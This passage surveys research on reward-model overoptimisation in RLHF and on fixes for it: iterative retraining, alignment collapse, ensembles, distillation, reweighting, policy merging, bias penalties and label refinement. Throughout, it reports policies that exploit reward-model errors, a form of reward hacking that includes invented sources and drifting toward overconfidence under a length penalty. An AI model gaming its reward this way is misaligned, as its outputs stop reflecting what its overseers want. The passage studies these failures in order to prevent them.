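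Heavier optimisation weakens this effect. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives the bad answer 96% of the time, so most new pairs contain that answer twice and give the reward model no training signal. Only about 80 in 1,000 pairs compare it with a better answer.

Fresh labels also do little to correct the reward model when it underrates good answers. The policy rarely writes those answers, so people rarely compare them, and the reward model can keep underrating them for many rounds. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, address this with a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and they use those estimates to choose which answers to compare. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a larger model simulating human choices. Their full method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000, but it combines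 several changes, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of fresh labels.

Collecting more labels on the original model's answers is a poor substitute for labelling the current policy's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard RLHF may not reach the best policy even with unlimited data. Its method reweights the old labels to make the reward model more accurate on the current policy's answers. This requires no new comparisons, but it can't show how people would judge answers unlike any they have labelled.

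### Four rounds in a controlled test

Wolf and colleagues used the gold-model design to measure the effect of retraining. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for research on simulated feedback, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs in place of people. The team then trained a new proxy reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for almost every configuration. The KL penalty was very weak ($\beta = 0.0001$), so the policy could move far from its starting point.

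They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; a sample of constant size from all rounds; all rounds pooled |
| Reward | Latest reward model; average score of all reward models so far; their lowest score; one model with their weights averaged |
| Starting policy | Original supervised model; latest policy; a mixture of the two |

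The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed in every round when the team pooled the data and restarted the policy from the original model. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence, however the team combined the data. Most configurations gained little after the third round, and all still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

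Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best. Most of the benefit probably came from having more comparisons (4,000 by the fourth round, against 1,000) rather than more varied answers, because a sample of constant size from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest data alone. But the number of comparisons can't explain all of the improvement over rounds. A reward model trained only on the latest data led to a much better policy in the fourth round than in the first, even though it was trained on no more comparisons.

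The first reward model may have been unusually weak, since it had only 1,000 comparisons and Gao and colleagues' reward models needed roughly 2,000 to do much better than chance. That would leave more room for improvement than a developer with a large dataset would have.

Combining reward models from different rounds was less useful than pooling data. For models with 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or weights did about as well as using only the latest model. For models with 160 million, using the average or lowest score came close to pooling data by the fourth round. Larger reward models generally did better.

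Wolf and colleagues also compared the distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. The two distributions grew more alike early in each round and then diverged again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round. Retraining therefore delayed the reward model's failure without preventing it. This comparison does not account for which answer received which score, so it would not detect a proxy whose scores have a realistic spread but go to the wrong answers.

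### Policies that have already overoptimised

A better reward model did not always repair a policy that an earlier one had damaged. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model had by then trained on fresh labels. Policies that restarted from the original model improved in every round, with the data sampled in the same way.

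The mixed starting point interpolates between the weights of the last round's starting policy and those of its final policy:

$$\pi_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ means continuing from the latest policy. Smaller values gave steady improvement on average, especially with the larger reward model, but did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most. Wolf and colleagues suspect that, with more rounds, interpolation could match or outperform restarting.

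The sum rule explains part of the damage. In the runs that interpolated or continued, the starting policy was also the reference for the KL penalty, so a corrected reward had to outweigh the earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues attribute some of the damage to long optimisation, which makes the policy's answers less varied, and an accurate reward model helps little once the policy has stopped writing good answers.

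These runs may exaggerate how hard recovery is, because each round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps with almost no penalty. A developer who stopped each round near the peak of the true reward would carry less damage into the next round. None of the runs used DPO.

Retraining might also never converge, because each reward model shapes the policy, and the policy generates the data for the next reward model. Wolf and colleagues apply a theorem, published by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, that guarantees convergence if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers. Optimisation against a reward generally violates this condition. In the exact solution with $\beta = 0.1$, raising an answer's score by 0.1 multiplies its odds by 2.7. With $\beta = 0.0001$, raising the score by only 0.001 would multiply the odds by about 22,000. Even if retraining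 converges, the reward model can be wrong about answers the policy never gives.

### The case that retraining entrenches errors

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, they argue that a policy can exploit a reward model's errors and then reinforce them through the data it generates. They call this *alignment collapse*.

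They treat training as a leader-follower game, also known as a Stackelberg game. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader and moves first. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, is the follower. It trains on the policy's answers and ends up with the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that fit them best. If $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the average proxy reward minus the KL penalty, the leader's full objective is $J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, and its gradient has two terms:

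$$\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J}_{\text{steering term}}$$

The ordinary term measures how a change in the policy affects the policy's reward when the reward model is fixed. The steering term measures how the same change affects the policy's later reward by changing the retrained reward model. PPO and similar methods compute only the ordinary term, so they keep making an overrated answer more likely even when the next retraining would lower its score.

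Including the steering term is equivalent to training on a different reward, which Gauthier and colleagues call the effective reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*(\theta)}(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; I(x,y)\big\rangle$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if the answer $y$ had slightly more weight in the training data. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction that would most increase the average score of the policy's answers. The added term is positive if training on $y$ would make the reward model score the policy's answers higher on average.

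Computing this exactly is impractical for large models, so Gauthier and colleagues approximate it by the effect of an answer on its own score. For a reward model that learns the true reward $r^*$ by minimising the squared error, the approximate effective reward is

$$\tilde r = r - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2\,(r - r^*)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Overrated answers lose reward and underrated ones gain it. Gauthier and colleagues call training on such a reward *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO). One version uses the true reward or true preferences. The other, called lookahead, estimates the error from how the reward model's latest update changed its scores. If the update lowered an answer's score, the answer was probably overrated.

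The approximation is easier to defend than the exact term. In the full game, the leader's objective is a high score from the next reward model, not a high true reward. The exact term therefore favours an answer if training on it would raise the scores of many other answers, whether or not they deserve the increase. The approximation ignores effects on other answers, so it always works against the error. The derivation alone therefore doesn't establish that a foresighted policy is better aligned, and most of the support has to come from experiments.

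### A simulation and a small language model

In the main simulation, an answer is a list of ten numbers, and the true reward peaks at one ideal answer. The reward model is a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 training steps and produces five new answers, and the reward model trains on the latest 50 answers and their exact true rewards. With standard training, the policy first moved towards the ideal answer and then drifted away. With FPO, using the true reward, it reached the ideal answer. The result held across five random seeds.

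Gauthier and colleagues explain that the failure occurred despite accurate labels because, by the time retraining corrects one overrated region, the policy has moved on to another. In a second simulation, an extreme case, the reward model can represent only a straight-line relationship. It can learn that more of some quality is better, but not that the best amount lies in the middle, so the policy can always find a direction in which the score keeps rising.

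For the language-model test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B for 500 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, and the method selected one by its score. They then trained the policy to imitate the selected answer, and trained the reward model on a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen copy of the original Llama model. The frozen copy also replaced human judges, and the answer to which it assigned a higher probability counted as the preferred one. Another language model, Qwen3.5 9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

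| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% figure overstates the value of foresight because this version consulted the simulated judge about all eight candidates before choosing one, whereas standard training consulted it only about the answer already chosen. In the formula for squared error, this advantage appears in the effective reward, $(1-c)\,r + c\,r^*$, which is a weighted average of the proxy and the true reward if $c = \gamma\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$ lies between 0 and 1. FPO with true preferences also lets the judge's view directly influence the choice of answer.

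Lookahead gives a fairer comparison, because it uses no extra judgements when choosing an answer. Its advantage is small. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, and the reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test (a two-sided test would give about 0.057). Each method was trained only once. However, the estimate itself worked well, agreeing with the simulated judge about 93% of the time on whether the reward model was overrating or underrating an answer.

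Another weakness is that the simulated judge prefers answers to which the original model assigns high probability. A correction based on its preferences therefore also keeps the policy near the original model, much as a KL penalty would. The training loss in this test had no KL penalty, so part of FPO's advantage may come from this effect. The win rates also compare trained models with one another, so they don't show that standard training made the model worse over time.

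The theory requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex, meaning it has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction around it. Neural networks generally don't satisfy this condition. Gauthier and colleagues checked their simulation at 81 points during training, and the condition failed at every one. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one computed from the full formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. In the language-model test, Gauthier and colleagues trained only the reward model's final layer, so the model had little capacity to correct itself. They describe that test as a proof of concept.

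### Why the two studies disagree

The conflicting conclusions come from very different training loops.

| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues: main simulation | Gauthier and colleagues: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 | 500 |
| New labels per round | 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Labels used for retraining | Latest round, a sample, or all | Latest 50 | Each new label once |
| Reward model | Restarts each round | Continues | Continues; final layer only |
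| Policy | Restarts, continues or interpolates | Continues | Continues |

Discarding old labels is probably the most important difference. When Gauthier and colleagues kept the full history of labels in their simulation, standard training came close to the ideal answer without any foresight. Keeping only the latest 500 of about 20,000 labels did not reliably prevent the collapse. The policy can return to an old error if the reward model loses the correction for it. Retaining every correction leaves fewer and fewer errors for the policy to exploit. Wolf and colleagues' result for pooled data fits this explanation.

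The reward model's capacity also matters. In the simulation, widening its two layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the collapse, even when it was trained on only the latest 50 labels. A small network may be able to fit the newest answers only by getting older ones wrong again.

Restarting the policy seems to make up for some forgetting in the reward model. Wolf and colleagues' policies did better than in the first round even when the reward model had only the latest labels, as long as the policy was restarted. Gauthier and colleagues never restarted their policy, yet their run with the full history succeeded, so continuing from the latest policy doesn't always lead to collapse. Their policy could move back towards the ideal answer at any time, but a language model whose outputs have lost their variety may be unable to.

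This reconciliation is an inference, since neither study varied all three choices together. The evidence on full history and network size also comes from an artificial problem with ten numbers. If the inference is right, retraining is most likely to entrench errors when a small reward model learns only from recent labels and the policy never restarts.

Asghari and colleagues provide some further evidence at a larger scale. Their *periodic RLHF* closely resembles Wolf and colleagues' most robust configuration. It retrains the reward model on all the data so far and restarts the policy after every 25,600 comparisons. Restarting more often improves the results but soon requires too much compute. Their *online RLHF* instead continues training both models after every 64 comparisons. Earlier methods of this kind improve for a while and then decline sharply.

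They prevented the decline with a small change to the policy's training signal. For an answer $y$ compared with $y'$, the signal is

$$P_\phi(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $P_\phi$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that $y$ wins. Without the small positive constant $\epsilon$, training pushes the loser down exactly as hard as it pushes the winner up. The constant makes the upward push slightly stronger. It gives the reward model no new information, so the decline it prevents is unlikely to come only from errors in the reward. Some of the damage in other continued runs may likewise come from the way the policy trains.

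Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than ordinary RLHF on a fixed dataset, but clearly worse than their online method with a reward model. Fresh labels therefore seem to be more useful when a separate reward model can generalise from them to other answers.

### Retraining on the reward model's own scores

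Human labels are expensive, so several methods from 2026 update the reward model using the policy's answers without asking people to compare them. Such an update can correct the reward model's errors only if it also uses information about the true reward from another source.

In SAVE, the method from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), none does after the start of training. SAVE starts with a reward model already trained on preference data and adds a second output, the *value*, which predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt.

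1. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores them, and SAVE subtracts the value from each score.
3. SAVE drops answers whose scores are close to the value. At first an answer must differ from it by at least 1.1 points, and this threshold falls to zero halfway through training.
4. The reward model trains to push the remaining high scorers further above the value and the low scorers further below it.
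5. The value output adjusts to the new average score, and the policy trains on the updated rewards.

SAVE avoids some false distinctions by comparing each answer's score with a value for the prompt. In one example, the policy gave two correct answers, "color cinematography" and "color motion-picture photography", which scored 7.5 and 7.7. A method that treats the highest and lowest scorers as a preference pair would train the reward model to separate them. SAVE treats both as good because they scored above the prompt's value of 5.4.

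Across six reward benchmarks, SAVE raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter reward model from 76.0% to 77.3%, while more training on existing labelled data gave 76.4%. A new policy trained with the improved reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval, against 51.7% with the original. Both gains are modest, and the accuracy gain was smaller with other reinforcement learning algorithms (76.5% and 76.8%) and with a different policy (76.7%).

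Training a reward model on its own scores can make it more consistent, which helps if most of its judgements are already right. But an overrated answer scores above the value, so SAVE trains the reward model to rate it even higher. Wang and colleagues argue that policy training naturally produces answers that the reward model misjudges, and that these make useful training data. Their proof assumes that a loss computed from the reward model's own scores grows with the true error. It doesn't show that the update moves a wrong score in the right direction. The benchmarks don't test this either, because they don't measure accuracy on the answers that the policy learned to exploit.

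### Letting a stronger model revise the reward

In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), new information comes from other language models. The policy, Qwen3 4B, learns creative writing and role-play, where no program can check the answers, so a larger model, Qwen3.5 27B, scores them against written criteria. Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 examines recent answers and their scores, looks for failures, and proposes changes to the reward system. It can change the criteria, how the scorer applies them, or how several scores are combined into one. The system then tests the current and proposed versions on the same stored answers. It adopts a change only if the change fixes the failure without making worse any rewards that were already working.

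Changing how a score works can matter as much as changing its criteria. Li and colleagues scored 20 answers with invented sources or similar signs of reward hacking. The answers averaged 0.96 out of 1 on a checklist, 0.71 on an ordinary quality score, and 0.42 on a score that deducts points for flaws.

A fixed reward can also stop distinguishing between answers. In one run, a checklist gave every answer to a prompt the same score on 19% of prompts at the start and 53% after 120 training steps. Such prompts provide no training signal for GRPO or DPO.

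The table gives average scores from three language-model judges, along with the share of writing outputs that showed predefined signs of reward hacking.

| Reward during training | Writing | Role-play | Reward hacking in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% |
| Fixed criteria for each task | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8% |
| Fixed criteria for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7% |
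| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% |

The improvement over fixed criteria was large in role-play but only about half a point in writing. Part of it may come from GPT-5.4's help, which the fixed systems lacked. Li and colleagues also started a new run with EvoRS's final reward system and kept it unchanged throughout. The resulting policy scored 56.3 in writing and 60.6 in role-play, hardly better than with the fixed criteria. GPT-5.4's final design was therefore not enough to produce the gain, and revising the reward as the policy changed seems to have mattered.

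EvoRS can correct errors that the original scorer would have repeated, but only if GPT-5.4 detects them. It has no human labels to reveal a mistake that GPT-5.4 and the scorer share. The test on stored answers covers only the policy's recent answers, so it can confirm that a revision fixes a known failure but not that the revision will work on the next round's answers.

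## Corrections that work with the labels already collected

Developers who can't afford new comparisons every round can still use the old ones to reduce error, though each available correction addresses only one source of it.

### Scores that depend on the training run

Part of a reward model's error depends on the random seed used in training. A second model trained on the same comparisons with a different seed is usually about as accurate on test pairs but overrates different unusual answers. An *ensemble* combines the scores of several such models, so one model's mistake has less effect.

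*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of one answer:

$$\bar r = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{UW}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The first way to combine the models' scores is to take the mean. The second, worst-case optimisation, uses the lowest score. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement, equal to $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores. Suppose four models give an answer 1 point and a fifth gives it 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the uncertainty-weighted score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 0. Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, whereas a large enough error in a single model can still dominate the mean.

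The paper tested ensembles of five reward models with the gold-model design. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30%, or up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those wrong labels, the mean score still led to overoptimisation, but the two more cautious scores did not. With PPO, the cautious scores prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

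Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, which used human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers. When single reward models selected Reddit summaries by best-of-n sampling, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the original policy's in 85.3% of cases on average. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles from one pretraining run and 90% for ensembles from five. Few developers can afford the five pretraining runs needed for that further gain.

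Even in the more varied ensembles, the models shared some errors. In training for helpfulness, the proportion of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and in training for summary quality, the summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models score borderline cases differently but extrapolate in the same way to answers far from their training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a matching theoretical result, in which ensembling removes independent errors but the policy converges on the optimum for the models' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

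Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error to about 45% of a single model's. But if the ensemble is frozen, so that the same five models label every round, the remaining error adds up under the sum rule like any shared bias.

### Distilling explicit rewards into a policy

DPO on hard labels sets no limit to the winner's lead in implicit reward. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, give training a finite target instead. They first train an explicit reward model $r$ on the preference pairs, then train the policy so that its implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ reproduces the gaps between the explicit scores:

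$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r,\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) + \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

In the earlier worked example, the proxy scored answer B only 0.2 points above A, so distillation stops once the implicit rewards differ by 0.2. The pairs need no human labels, so developers can add as many as they like. They can also compute all the scores before training begins. If the pairs cover every possible answer, the result is exactly the best policy for $r$, so it also reproduces the effects of $r$'s errors.

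To guard against those errors, Fisch and colleagues replace the single reward model with a family $\mathcal S$ of plausible ones. They look for the policy with the largest improvement over the reference model according to the least favourable member:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal S}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\Big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

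In practice, the method minimises the distillation loss for whichever member of the reward family the policy currently matches best, plus a penalty for departing from the reference model. This is not always equivalent to finding the policy with the best worst case. If one reward favours A and another favours B by the same amount, that policy is the reference model itself, but training with a weak penalty would fit the policy to one of the two rewards. The two problems are equivalent if the family also contains every weighted average of its members.

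The main experiment tested a bias towards length. Fisch and colleagues treated one reward model's scores of Reddit summaries as the true quality, and built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For the version of distillation that uses a family of reward models, they trained five on samples with different shares of long winners. Distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data. But they designed the five-model family for a bias they already knew about. A family that is too small may contain no good reward model, and one that is too varied keeps the policy at the reference model, because every change scores worse under some member.

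### Reweighting old comparisons

Ensembles and distillation don't change which answers the reward model learns from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* addresses the response shift directly by giving more weight to old comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. If $\pi_0$ wrote the old answers and $\pi_t$ is the current policy, the reward model minimises

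$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old pairs}}\big[w\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad w = \frac{\pi_t(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_t(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

Weighting the loss by $w$ requires no new judgements, because people's choice between two given answers doesn't depend on which model wrote them. With unlimited data, the weighted loss on old answers equals the ordinary loss on new ones.

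With limited data, the method depends on a few comparisons. In the earlier example of a rare bad answer, about two in 1,000 old pairs contain that answer. After a round with $\beta = 0.2$, each of these pairs gets a weight of about 113, so together they count as much as the 225 that 1,000 fresh pairs would contain, though they still represent only two human judgements. A set of 1,000 old pairs also has about a one in seven chance of containing no such pair, in which case weighting cannot correct for the missing judgements.

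The problem gets worse as the policy moves further from the original. In Bai and colleagues' run, answers became on average more than $e^{25}$ times as likely as under the original policy. Answers whose probability grew by at least that factor must together make up less than one in 70 billion of the original policy's answers, so an old dataset will contain practically none of them. The weights are still defined, because a language model gives every answer some probability, but the paper's bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight. If that weight doubles, keeping the same guarantee takes roughly four times as many comparisons.

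The language-model experiments kept training stable by raising the weights to the power 0.001, which shrinks a weight of $e^{50}$ to about 1.05. But the weighted loss is then much closer to the ordinary loss on old answers than to the loss on new ones.

On Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B, three rounds nevertheless raised the win rate against the dataset's own summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. However, the method also replaces the reference model with the latest policy in each round. In a separate set of single runs, PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with the moving reference 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain came without reweighting. The rest could come from the weights or from retraining the reward model, which changes its random errors. The ablations did not include a reward model retrained without the weights, which would have separated these two explanations.

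### Merging past policies into the reference model

Moving the reference model helped in those experiments, but it also lets errors add up from round to round. TPMM-DPO, Fu and Xue's method, uses a merged reference model whose parameters are a weighted average of those of all policies so far:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\alpha_t\,\theta_t, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0,\quad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

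Training keeps the old policies fixed and adjusts only the weights $\alpha_t$ so that the merged model gives preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. An additional term discourages putting all the weight on a single policy.

The sum rule suggests why merging slows the build-up of errors. For models that differ only slightly, averaging parameters roughly averages their log-probabilities. With a frozen reward and equal weights, $T$ rounds of merging then move the policy only as far as $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1T$ rounds with the latest policy as the reference, so ten rounds have the effect of about 2.9. An error still accumulates, but each round adds less to it than the one before.

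Much of the benefit depends on how the weights are chosen. With 10% of labels flipped, merging brought the third-round win rate to 68.4%, but a simple average of past policies reached only 63.7%, and learned weights without the term that spreads them out reached 63.0%. Merging also raised the win rate from 63.9% to 70.8% when no labels were flipped, so it can't work only by averaging out label noise.

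With 70% of labels flipped, the win rate still fell from round to round, because every trained policy had learned from mostly wrong labels. If the same labels also determine the weights, the policies that learned those mistakes best get more weight. Three rounds with a single model are also too few to test the slow growth that the sum rule predicts.

### Penalising a known bias

When developers know what a reward model overrates, they can subtract it from the score. For length, a common form is

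$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer. With $\lambda = 4$, an answer that is 50 tokens longer than its rival must score more than 2 points higher to win. DICE applies a similar penalty to its implicit reward.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) object in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can make the policy exploit another. For example, suppose a reward model adds 1 point for each standard deviation of length and 0.5 points for each standard deviation of confidence, and that confident answers tend to be shorter, with a correlation of −0.5. If both features are normally distributed and $\beta = 1$, the best policy's average confidence changes by $0.5 - 0.5\times1 = 0$ standard deviations, because rewarding length lowers confidence as much as rewarding confidence raises it. If the reward for length is removed,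 average confidence rises by half a standard deviation, even though the reward for confidence has not changed.

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, using four random seeds for each penalty strength.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
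| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the change. This may be because expressions of doubt take up tokens, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. The shift towards confidence may not have caused the whole 15-point fall in accuracy, since shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that the model needed. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked.

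They also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of test answers can reliably detect substitution, even one that includes the true reward of every answer. In their proof, the same corrected reward gives identical test results in four cases that differ only in the reference model. But training leads to a clean success in one case, a success with side effects in another, substitution in the third and overcorrection in the fourth. To tell these apart, developers have to compare the policies trained with and without the correction, and measure other features as well as the targeted one. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with this evidence.

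One of those corrections cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to AlpacaEval's prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of these were more biased towards short answers than they had been towards long ones.

The argument also applies to implicit rewards, because a DPO-trained policy is the best policy for its own implicit reward, and changing that reward shifts the probabilities of answers in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues include DPO-like methods in their theory, although their training experiment used an explicit reward. In a method like DICE, a length penalty could make confident answers win in one round, and the next round's implicit reward would then favour confidence directly.

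### Repairing demonstrations when comparisons are unreliable

A penalty needs a known bias, but some labellers just make many mistakes. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) uses comparisons to repair the example answers from supervised training rather than to train the policy. The method still needs new comparisons in every round, and each round has five steps.

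1. Split the example answers into two halves and fine-tune one model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the other half, where it can't repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the labeller to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace existing answers that lose, up to a limit such as 15% of the dataset, starting with the most confident judgements.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the repaired dataset.

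In one test, versions of Gemma 2B wrote the example answers and judged the comparisons, and the policy was the larger Mistral 7B. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems. cDPO is a version of DPO designed for randomly flipped labels.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| IPO | 36.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
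| cDPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| Label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to a conflict over $\beta$. A small value let the policy overoptimise the unreliable comparisons, while a large one kept it too close to a starting model that had learned from faulty examples. DPO did improve the model when they gave it perfectly reliable comparisons. The loss functions designed for noise helped little, probably because the small model's mistakes were systematic rather than random.

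Label refinement avoids the conflict by restarting from the pretrained model, so no mistakes carry over in the policy's weights. But wrong answers that the labeller accepts remain in the dataset. The method also needs the labeller's comparisons. When Ye and colleagues replaced examples with new answers without asking the labeller, performance fell in all four of their settings.

According to Ye and colleagues, the dataset improves as long as the labeller picks the better answer more than half the time, but this is enough only if the new answers are at least as accurate as the existing ones. Suppose 80% of the existing answers and 50% of the new ones are right, and errors in the two are independent. The dataset then improves only if the labeller is right in more than 80% of comparisons between a right and a wrong answer, and it gets worse below that. So the dataset may become harder to repair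 as it improves.

A small study with paid workers gave some sign of this. The workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers, and up to a minute for each comparison. Over two rounds, label refinement improved the model more than DPO did, but the workers chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round. Ye and colleagues didn't compare their method with reinforcement learning that uses an explicit reward model, which might make better use of the same comparisons than DPO does.
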